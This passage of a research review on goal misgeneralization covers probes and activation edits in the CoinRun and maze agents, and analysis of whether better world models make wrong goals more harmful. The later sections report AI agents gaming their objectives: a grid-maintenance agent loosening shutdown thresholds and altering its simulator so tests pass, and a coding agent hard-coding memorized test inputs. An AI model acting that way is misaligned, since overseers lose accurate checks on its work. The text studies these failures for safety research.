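Langosco and colleagues had already examined the actor and critic of their own CoinRun agent. These were separate networks on top of shared convolutional layers, which process the image, so any information about the coin in those layers was available to both.

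They first compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Although the coin was the only source of reward, the critic had learned to predict reward from the agent's surroundings at the end of the level.

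They then made the end wall permeable. If the agent were following its critic's estimates, it should have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate in a typical episode was highest just to the left of the wall. The agent could do this because the critic's estimates shape the actor during training but aren't used to choose actions afterwards. In training, moving right was a good choice all the way to the coin, where the episode ended, so the actor was never trained to stop. Training did push the critic to recognize the last few steps, because reward was close.

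Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have predicted that the agent would go to the wall, and would have been wrong every time. The critic's estimates were more useful for ruling out a goal, since they correctly suggested that the agent was not pursuing the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps show how much the critic's estimate would change with a tiny change in each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but they sometimes highlighted the coin too, along with enemies and buzzsaws. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the coin may therefore have had some importance for the critic. This need not conflict with the comparison of 950 images, because removing a coin changes many pixels at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. Averaging over many images can also hide effects that go in opposite directions.

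The evidence about the actor is similarly mixed. Langosco and colleagues' agents did slightly better than a policy blind to the coin, but they may not have been responding to it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 CoinRun levels with moved coins. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The researchers think the agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the end wall with the coin in full view behind it. Any influence the coin had on these actors was small.

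### A coin detector in standard levels

An earlier study found something that looked very much like a representation of the coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place. The network failed only about one level in 200. They searched its third convolutional layer for combinations of channels that contributed to the critic's estimate, and several matched recognizable objects, such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins.

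The coin feature usually raised the critic's estimate, which here approximates the probability of completing the level. The estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Hilton and colleagues call this a hallucination. The jump is good evidence that the critic responded to something coin-like, though the nearby wall may have contributed.

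They also noticed the difficulty that would matter later. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so the critic can divide the credit between them in many ways. They give the first two rows of this table as a toy example, in which the estimate should rise by 2% at the end of a level. The third row adds the division that Langosco and colleagues' critic most resembles:

| Credit given to each | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
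|---|---|---|---|
| Coin +1%, wall +1% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Coin +3%, wall −1% | +2% | +3% | −1% |
| Coin 0%, wall +2% | +2% | 0% | +2% |

Only the first column occurs in standard levels, so training on them gives no reason to prefer any row. A network could even contain an accurate coin detector and still end up in the third row.

Hilton and colleagues tested some of their features by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction of a feature in the layer's activations, multiplying the activations by

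$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes everything along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with almost no effect on its other failures. That is strong evidence that the network used the feature. However, the share was 32.20% when they left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. They made a similar edit for left-moving enemies but not for coins. The lesson for coins is that finding no single coin feature would not prove that a network has no information about them.

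The label "coin" also fits the feature only partly. The feature responded strongly to a white square that the game draws in the top left when the agent runs right at full speed. Coins had never appeared in the left half of the image in training, because the view is centred on the agent and the coin was always ahead of it. An agent that runs past a moved coin sees it on the left, where the later layers had never processed one.

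This network was among those that ran past the coin in the first experiments with moved coins, in 2021. When researchers applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to it in the altered levels, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. No single feature picked out coins, and several mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The coin detector may have depended on its usual surroundings, but these results don't establish that. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, and the researchers selected a new set of features from them. The old detector may have kept working but had too little effect on the critic for the method to select it.

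Hilton and colleagues also proposed a more general idea, the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. Networks trained on 100 levels had an average of 20% interpretable features and completed about 63% of new levels. With 100,000 training levels, the averages were about 84% and 99%. The judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

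Even if the hypothesis is true, it would not have predicted the CoinRun agent's failure. Standard levels vary enough in layout for a coin feature to form, but the coin is always at the end. An agent can therefore have features that look sensible to a researcher and still pursue the wrong goal.

### Missing knowledge, or a coin that nobody found

According to all these findings, the coin has little influence on what the trained agent does, but the findings conflict on whether the network detects it. Nearly all of them can be explained if the middle layers respond to coin-like patterns and the later layers give those patterns little weight when the usual wall is absent. Trinh and colleagues would then have missed the coin because they looked too late in the network. But they studied a different network from Hilton and colleagues, who trained theirs for about ten times as long as Langosco and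 colleagues did, so it is also possible that some CoinRun agents develop a coin detector and others don't.

Suppose first that the agent studied by Trinh and colleagues has no information about the coin at any layer. It then fails because it lacks knowledge. Its training allows this, because an agent has to preserve only the distinctions that its tasks test. A monitor that read its activations during play could never warn that the agent was running past a coin. Finding before deployment that the information was absent would still be a useful warning, because it would rule out getting coins as the agent's goal, but researchers would have to work out what the goal was.

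If the agent does encode the coin but nobody has found the encoding, a probe at the right layer could track the coin and flag when the agent passes it. The failure would then lie in how later layers use the information, as it did for the robot policies that encoded the requested object but reached for another.

The evidence suggests that the agent's penultimate layer does not represent the coin, but it leaves open whether earlier layers do. A fairly simple experiment could help distinguish an agent that lacks knowledge of the coin from one that represents it but ignores it. Researchers could train probes to detect the coin at every layer, using images with coins in unusual places, and compare an ordinary agent with one that had randomly placed coins in 2% of its training levels. If the probes worked equally well on both agents, missing knowledge could not explain why only the ordinary agent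 ignores the coin.

On the first reading, a richer environment model might prevent the failure. One way to get such a model is to train the network to predict the next image as well as to earn reward. The simulators that Zhang probed are trained to predict, and they represent small objects. In Pong, linear probes found the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. The probes did less well in Breakout, perhaps because it has more objects on the screen, and CoinRun is even more cluttered. Zhang did not test whether this information changes an agent's goal.

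An agent that represented the coin could learn to pursue it, but standard levels would still give the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

In Armstrong and colleagues' main experiment, their company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from standard levels, labelled with rewards, with unlabelled images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent trained to pursue the average of the two reached the coin in 65.42% of new levels. ACE could distinguish the two goals from the images, but a person was needed to identify the intended one. To improve the result, the researchers had someone look at one typical image for each hypothesis and choose the right one. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, with no reward from the game, the agent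 reached the coin in 71.70% of levels.

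## The maze agent, which represents the cheese and often goes elsewhere

It is unclear whether the CoinRun agent registers the coin, but the maze agent clearly represents the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found that the network encodes the cheese's position, and by editing that encoding they could often send the mouse somewhere else. Yet the mouse often walks away from the cheese even though the network encodes where it is.

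The network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each move the mouse could make. The mouse starts at the bottom left. In training, the cheese was at a random spot within the top right 5 by 5 squares. Reaching it gave the only reward and ended the episode. By the end of training, the mouse got the cheese nearly every time. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

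The mouse must have learned more than "go to the corner". Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first described the work in a blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. A commenter there pointed out that the cheese moved around within its training region, so a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. The proxy goal must be more like heading for the top right and then for any cheese nearby.

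### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the mouse's routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the region where it appeared during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes.

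Someone who always predicted "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. To do better, Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of maze features into a probability:

$$p(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1d_1+b_2d_2+b_3d_3)}}.$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance between the same two points. The fitted weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ were all negative, so a greater distance made the mouse less likely to get the cheese. On held-out mazes, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, with slightly under 40% fewer errors than always predicting that the mouse would get the cheese.

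| Feature | Accuracy using it alone | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Whether the mouse goes to the cheese depends most on how far the cheese is from the corner. In one maze shown by Turner and colleagues, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't make a two-square detour.

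The number of steps could matter simply because the mouse picks its moves at random from the network's probabilities. A longer walk gives it more chances to go wrong, even if its preference for the cheese is just as strong. Mini and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. In a pair of mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths, the longer path made the mouse far less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square itself.

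The straight-line distance to the cheese is an odd factor, because if the agent only sought reward soon, its behavior would depend on how far it had to walk, not on the straight-line distance. Turner had predicted before the project that the straight-line distance would matter, and Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness helps to activate the pursuit of cheese. I would not put much weight on this, if only because the two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886.

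 In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, Turner and colleagues found that the straight-line distance did not improve some of the regressions at all.

The same three features had mostly the same effects in Langosco and colleagues' networks with training regions of sizes 3 to 15. The networks with training regions of sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

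A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and each position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the picture. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the values are positive where the cheese is and mostly negative elsewhere.

They then tested whether the mouse's behaviour depends on these channels and, if so, whether that is because the channels encode the cheese's position or something else, such as the walls. They ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in the 11 channels with values from another maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the other maze, and its behaviour should not change when the cheese is in the same place in both.

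Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly through information about the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

A second measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

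| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Turner thought these differences were smaller than they would be if the channels depended only on the cheese. But this average includes many squares where the cheese doesn't affect the best move, so the test at decision squares is more informative.

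### Moving the cheese inside the network

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false value in that channel should draw the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single number in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked towards the part of the maze corresponding to that number's position.

To measure how well this works, they took the direct route from the start to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

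$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are not success rates. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would have only a 2.6% chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away, although it could still get there after a few wrong turns.

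The closest thing to a success rate is a rough estimate in the comments under the blog post. Turner guessed there that, in the largest mazes, editing about 11 numbers would send the mouse towards the top left about 50% of the time and towards the bottom right about 14% of the time.

The edits work less well the farther the target is from the route between the start and the top right corner. They raise the chance of reaching a target at every distance, but that chance is lower to begin with for distant targets. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also track it in other ways. But the mouse tends to ignore locations far from the corner, whether they contain real cheese or are targets set by an edit.

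Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese when the mouse is at the start. Subtracting it throughout an episode made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved exactly as if the maze had no cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in others, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese.

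Turner, in *Maze-solving agents* (2023), made a similar vector for the top-right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which a path reached farther into that corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

### From the cheese's position to a direction

A follow-up project studied the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. In mazes like those in training, when this channel's total activation was high, the route to the cheese almost certainly led up, and the mouse went up.

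When the cheese was outside its training region, a high total no longer meant that the cheese was up. The mouse still went up in 95% of 1,000 such mazes, usually the wrong way. So the channel is better described as "go up" than as "the cheese is up". Training could not separate the two descriptions because the routes to the cheese and to the corner nearly always began the same way. Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right, and channel 21 seems to mean "go down or left".

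If channel 121 pushes the mouse up when it shouldn't, suppressing the channel should help when the cheese is at the bottom. In 1,000 15-by-15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, editing the channel raised how often the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%, a difference far too large to be chance. But almost any edit that discouraged upward moves would help in these mazes, so the result confirms what the channel does without showing that it is the source of the failure. In one test maze, switching off 16 important channels at once changed the mouse's moves a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so the information is spread over many channels.

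The project's hypothesis is that many such components each contribute toward a move, some in response to the cheese and some in response to the corner, and that later layers add up these contributions. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the components respond to the route to the corner.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) used probes to look for information about the cheese throughout the network, in 15 by 15 mazes without internal walls. At most layers, probes could detect almost perfectly whether there was any cheese, which is unsurprising near the input, where the cheese is visible. But at the layer where Mini and colleagues found their channels, a single activation was enough to detect it, and a probe could predict the distance between mouse and cheese with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Even from the network's final action scores, a probe could detect the cheese 90% of the time.

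The cheese nevertheless changed the mouse's direction only when it was nearby. Its effect on the later layers fell sharply as the mouse moved away diagonally, and was small at a distance of about four squares. A probe that detects the cheese at the final layer is detecting a difference in the action scores, so distant cheese must still affect those scores a little, but usually too little to change the move.

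These results are some evidence against another explanation, that the mouse wants distant cheese but can't work out the way. In training, it only had to find routes towards the top right, and a convolutional network passes information across the picture a short distance at a time. If it can't find other routes, part of the failure is a lack of capability. But a maze without walls has no route to work out, and distant cheese still had little effect there. Turner and colleagues also show a maze in which the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and then leaves for the corner. The empty mazes can't settle the matter for ordinary mazes, though, because they are very unlike those in training and the mouse didn't head consistently for the corner in them either.

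*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) adds little to this, because it mostly describes single mazes without controls. In one maze without cheese, the mouse moved up with a probability of over 80%. Trim and Grayston saw no single early-layer channel that picked out the cheese, but the cheese stood out when they grouped pixels by their values across all the first layer's channels. That fits the other evidence that the network detects the cheese early and represents it more compactly later.

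### A belief or a motive?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, arguing that moving the cheese should change the mouse's model of the cheese's location, not the mouse's motivations.

Turner replied that a motivation is made of parts that are not motivations. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that depends on where the cheese is, including channel 55. Grietzer replied that several channels hold the cheese's position but seem to push the mouse toward it under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

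The commenter also objected that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent, because if an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to know which false belief would lead it to do what one wants. Turner agreed and said the main aim was to understand how motivations form.

The dispute is partly about words, but it affects whether channel 55 can be used to predict what the mouse will do. A strong signal would indicate that the mouse was about to go for the cheese if the channel held a motive, but if it holds a belief, the signal will be there whether or not the mouse goes.

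The evidence favours the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it has no effect, which would be expected if the network had already detected the cheese and a stronger signal added no information. Editing the represented position of the cheese to somewhere far from the corner fails to attract the mouse, and real cheese that far away often fails too. Grietzer's observation about the different channels is compatible with this interpretation, because a network can keep several copies of a belief and use them for different things.

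The same doubt applies to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of going there. A commenter on Turner's post proposed that the vector makes the agent act as if a path reached the corner, because the two mazes used to make the vector differed in whether one did.

An experiment could separate belief from motive by training a new mouse with a reward for getting the cheese in mazes with grey walls and a penalty for getting it in mazes with red walls. The mouse would have to reach an exit in both. Researchers would then find the channels that track the cheese and edit them to represent a false position. If the channels hold a belief about where the cheese is, the mouse should approach the false position when the walls are grey and avoid it when they are red. If they hold a motive to approach, the mouse should be drawn to the false position in both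 kinds of maze.

Researchers could look for an edit to the existing network that makes the mouse go to distant cheese at its actual location, without changing the output of a probe for the cheese's position. Finding one would be much better evidence of a motive than anything found so far.

### What people predicted

Before publishing the results, Turner (username TurnTrout) invited readers to predict them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). Shard theory is the view that training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called "shards", which different contexts activate. Only a handful of people posted probabilities, and one of them had already discussed the findings with the team.

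| Prediction | Probabilities given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe halfway through the network finds the cheese's position with over 70% accuracy | 60% to 80% | Likely, given the 11 channels, but the team published no score |
| The team will conclude that there are at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the corner | 60% to 85% | Broadly yes |
| The agent has several goals that depend on context | 15% to 60% | Yes, in the team's judgement |
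| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 1% to 40% | Partly; one number is often enough, but the team did not test the 75% threshold |

Most respondents expected the basic pattern, in which the mouse heads for the top right and goes for cheese when it is close. They disagreed much more about the network's internals. One put the probability that the network plans towards a single objective at 80%, and another put it at 0.5%. The answer to this question is also the least certain, because the team that decided it favoured shard theory.

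One person predicted which distances would matter after controlling for the others, and did well. They gave probabilities of 90%, 73% and 70% to the three features that Mini and colleagues kept. Their most confident prediction, at 92%, was that the number of steps from the cheese to the corner would also matter, but it failed because the effect of that distance changed direction once the regression included the others.

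Another respondent anticipated the dispute about belief. When asked whether the network would contain an obviously interpretable influence on the mouse's decisions, this person put the probability at about 99% if detecting the cheese counted and 15% if the influence had to appear near the output.

A commenter later proposed a bet that bears directly on the rival hypothesis that better knowledge of the environment leads to the intended goal. The commenter offered even odds that a mouse trained the same way with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns an explicit world model, would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes. That result would have somewhat surprised Turner. Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment.

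### Maze features or internal state?

The regression on three maze features predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy. No published predictor based on the network's internal state has a comparable score. The cheese channels would be a poor basis for one if they were read as a sign of the goal, because they track the cheese whether or not the mouse fetches it. Reading them that way would mean predicting cheese every time, which is 71.4% accurate.

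An observer could also read the cheese's position from the channels and calculate its distance from the corner, but that distance is already visible in the picture of the maze. Channel 121 predicts upward moves very well when its total is high, but it comes so late in the network that using it is only slightly better than reading the action probabilities.

The internal work showed how the mouse would respond to an intervention. The maze features could not have shown that changing one number would redirect it. The channels also showed that this network could pursue the cheese, which is useful when listing candidate goals.

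Mini and colleagues fitted the regression to about 4,200 test mazes in which they had already watched the mouse succeed or fail, so it doesn't really give advance warning either. A fairer comparison would fit one predictor to the maze features and another to the network's activations at the start of each episode, using only mazes like those in training, and test both on mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Both might do badly, because the mouse nearly always gets the cheese in training, which leaves hardly any failures to learn from.

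## Whether a better environment model makes a wrong goal more harmful

The maze agent often walks away from the cheese even though its network encodes the cheese's position, so good information about an environment doesn't ensure a good goal. Based on Ngo and colleagues' argument about planners, such information might even make a bad goal more harmful.

### The planning argument

The argument is about agents like PlaNet, which plan with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. Ngo and colleagues need only a few sentences to make it. To reach a conclusion about harm, the argument needs five premises:

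1. The agent chooses actions by predicting where they lead and scoring the predicted states.
2. The reward model has a systematic bias, so it gives high scores to some states that the designers don't want.
3. Improving the transition model leaves that bias in place.
4. With better predictions, the agent reaches the states it scores highly more often.
5. Reaching those states does more harm than trying to reach them and failing.

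Ngo and colleagues claim only that a better transition model could let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal, and they offer no experiment. They add that the better model would probably reduce capability failures. Whether it makes the agent more harmful therefore depends on which kind of failure does more harm. If capability failures were the main danger, the better model would be an improvement even with the wrong goal.

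There is some mathematical support for treating the two components' errors as separate. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, studied agents that practise entirely on trajectories predicted by their own models. Let $J$ be the total reward that a policy would really earn and $\hat J$ the total that the learned models predict for it. Then

$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

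where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors of the reward model and the transition model, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step discounts a reward. $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and on how sharply the environment, the reward and the policy respond to small changes. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, $C=40$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}=0.1$. Cutting the transition model's error from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the second term from 4 to 0.4, but the first term stays at 1. More practice doesn't remove a biased reward either. Timor and colleagues prove that averaging over more imagined trajectories reduces the effect of random noise in the rewards but not the effect of a bias.

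The bound held in all 525 simulated cases, though it was typically about 65 times larger than the real difference. It also applies to a policy already chosen, whereas a planner searches for policies that score highly under its models. The result therefore supports the premise that the bias remains, but it doesn't show that harm rises.

### A ten-step route to the wrong door

Suppose the delivery robot plans a ten-step route to the blue door. Each step goes as predicted with probability $q$, and one mistake ruins the trip, so the robot arrives with probability $q^{10}$. If giving the parcel to a stranger does 10 units of harm and a ruined trip does none, the expected harm is $10q^{10}$.

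In a version of the example with different harms, the parcel contains a magazine, so delivering it to the wrong flat does only 2 units of harm, but a ruined trip ends with the robot falling down the stairs onto somebody, which does 10.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of reaching the blue door | Expected harm if misdelivery is the danger | Expected harm if accidents are the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
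| 0.9 | 35% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 9.9 | 2.1 |

The robot has the same wrong goal in both cases, and the better model makes one much worse and the other much better. For a route of $n$ steps, the expected harm is

$$H=q^{n}\,h_{\text{goal}}+(1-q^{n})\,h_{\text{accident}},$$

so improving $q$ raises the harm exactly when reaching the wrong goal is worse than the average failed attempt.

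The length of the route affects how suddenly the change comes. Over 100 steps, the robot reaches the door about 0.003% of the time with an accuracy of 0.9, 37% with 0.99, and 90% with 0.999. A robot that had never completed its wrong errand could start completing it regularly after a modest improvement. But these figures hold only if the robot can't recover from a mistake. A planner that makes a new plan after every step often can, so its success would depend less sharply on $q$.

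### Why failed attempts might be harmless

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the case where the wrong goal is the danger. It compares an agent that acts without any information about its environment with one that knows the environment and optimizes the wrong objective. An example of the first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably just fall over. The paper also describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent acts at random, it is unlikely to get a change accepted. If it is very capable and its objective is to minimize outages while passing safety simulations, it can loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then modify the simulator so that the tests still pass.

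They also prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law, which is that limited optimization of an imperfect objective can be better than either none or a great deal. In their model, the agent starts with a set of equally good policies and shifts towards those that its objective scores highly:

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\lambda\,\hat r(\pi)},$$

where $\hat r(\pi)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure.

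Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 policies. To the designer, 499 are worth 0, 500 are worth 1, and one is a disaster worth −20. The agent's objective scores these three kinds 0, 1 and 2 respectively. Choosing at random gives the designer an average value of 0.48. With $\lambda=1$ the average rises to 0.65, because the agent chooses the good policies more often and the disaster is still very rare. With $\lambda=5$ the average falls to −3.8, and it approaches −20 as $\lambda$ grows.

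Marklund and colleagues point out that common ways of limiting an agent, such as stopping its training early, can be seen as limits on how much it learns about its environment. On that reading, $\lambda$ is a rough stand-in for the quality of the environment model, and a better model helps at first even when the goal is slightly wrong. But the theorem shows only that some imperfect objective, with some value of $\lambda$, will beat acting without information. It doesn't cover every wrong goal that training might produce.

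The claim that great capability leads to catastrophe depends on stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can't use how good one outcome is to infer how good others are, or at least not those outside the same group. The claim also assumes a setting where an ignorant agent is useless but harmless. That is reasonable for software that needs somebody's approval to change anything, but much less reasonable for a heavy robot at the top of a staircase, which could fall on someone.

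### Planning with a flawed model

A planner with a bad transition model can do damage whatever its goal is. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) explains one way this happens. A flawed transition model may predict states that could never occur. A reward function can give such a state any value and still be perfectly accurate about every state the agent can reach. The planner may then pursue an impossible state because it happens to have a high score. In the paper's experiments, even "perfect" reward functions could lead to catastrophic planning failure.

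This complicates the premise that improving the transition model has no effect on the reward model's errors. If the transition model stops predicting impossible states, the reward model no longer has to score them, so its errors on those states stop mattering. The robot's error about doors would remain, because blue doors are real and were paired with reward throughout training. Better predictions would not make the robot score them any lower.

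*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect trouble from flawed models. It calls two transition models "exploitable" if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, the robot's model might underestimate how often the lift breaks down and so rank the lift above the stairs, when an accurate model would rank the stairs higher because they get more parcels delivered. If an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even over a small range, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one rates every policy the same. So almost any error in the model will lead the agent to misjudge some comparison between policies, though not necessarily one that affects what it does.

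The same work derives a planning horizon within which these mistakes stay below a chosen size. A more accurate model should allow a longer horizon, which is useful if the agent's goal is right. If the goal is wrong, the agent makes fewer mistakes but can also plan reliably for versions of that goal that take longer to reach.

*When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, provides weaker evidence of model error. Khassanov trained DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its learned model, on a maze task with very sparse rewards. After 500,000 steps, the average reward was 1.50 in the agent's imagined trajectories and 0.03 in its real experience, and the agent had hardly learned the task. With more frequent rewards, the difference between the two averages stayed below 0.05.

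Khassanov also reports that the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions are from its estimates after it sees the next observation, gave an internal warning of the problem by falling about 50,000 steps before it began. This claim deserves little weight because the published table has values only every 100,000 steps, and imagined reward was already 50 times real reward at the first of these checkpoints after training began. The reported correlation of −0.91 is also unsurprising, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly whether or not one gives warning of the other. The claimed fourteenfold improvement from three remedies is an untested prediction.

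Even if the numbers are right, this agent was not competently pursuing a proxy goal. According to its model, it was succeeding, but it was making almost no progress. A more accurate model would presumably have helped.

### More capable agents with wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the best-known experiments on capability and wrong objectives, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine faulty reward functions across simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks of different sizes on each faulty reward, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and also measured the true reward.

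In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell sharply once capability passed some threshold. In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road and never merged. The average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the average commute got much longer because the people on the slip road were stuck.

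The experiment that came closest to improving an agent's knowledge of its environment used the COVID simulation, in which the agent set the level of social distancing and its reward left out the political cost. When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent more accurate information about infections, it earned about the same faulty reward and a slightly lower true reward. The drop in true reward is in the direction the planning argument predicts, but it was small, and testing improves what the agent knows about the present state rather than its model of how infections spread.

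There was also an exception. In one version of Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but the agents earned reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived much longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score too. Pursuing a wrong goal more competently does no harm if it also brings about what the designer wanted. (A few agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.)

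Pan and colleagues trained their agents on wrong rewards, which is a different fault from goal misgeneralization. The difference has limited importance for the planning argument, because that argument starts from a biased objective, however the agent acquired it. The larger problem is that nobody measured the agents' environment models. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't justify using capability as a measure of model quality here, because it doesn't cover agents that each pursue a single objective. A larger network might also have improved the agents' control of the car or plane without improving their predictions.

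More recent studies of language models give mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), optimizing the visible reward in small grid worlds didn't improve a hidden measure of safety and sometimes made it worse. Models with up to 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible cheating began only in models that could predict what their evaluator would accept. This suggests that knowledge of one part of the environment, the evaluator, may matter more than general ability.

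Greater capability seemed to help in Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues' *SpecBench* (2026), which measures how coding agents behave when they can see only some of a program's tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests check that the same features work together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger agents passed more of the hidden tests, but even the best scored lower on these than on the visible ones. This gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

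Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues interpret the gap as reward hacking, and some of it clearly was, since one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent that can't make the parts of a large program fit together would also produce a gap. Stronger models should be better at this, and so have smaller gaps even if they are just as likely to game the tests. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that capability makes a wrong objective less harmful.

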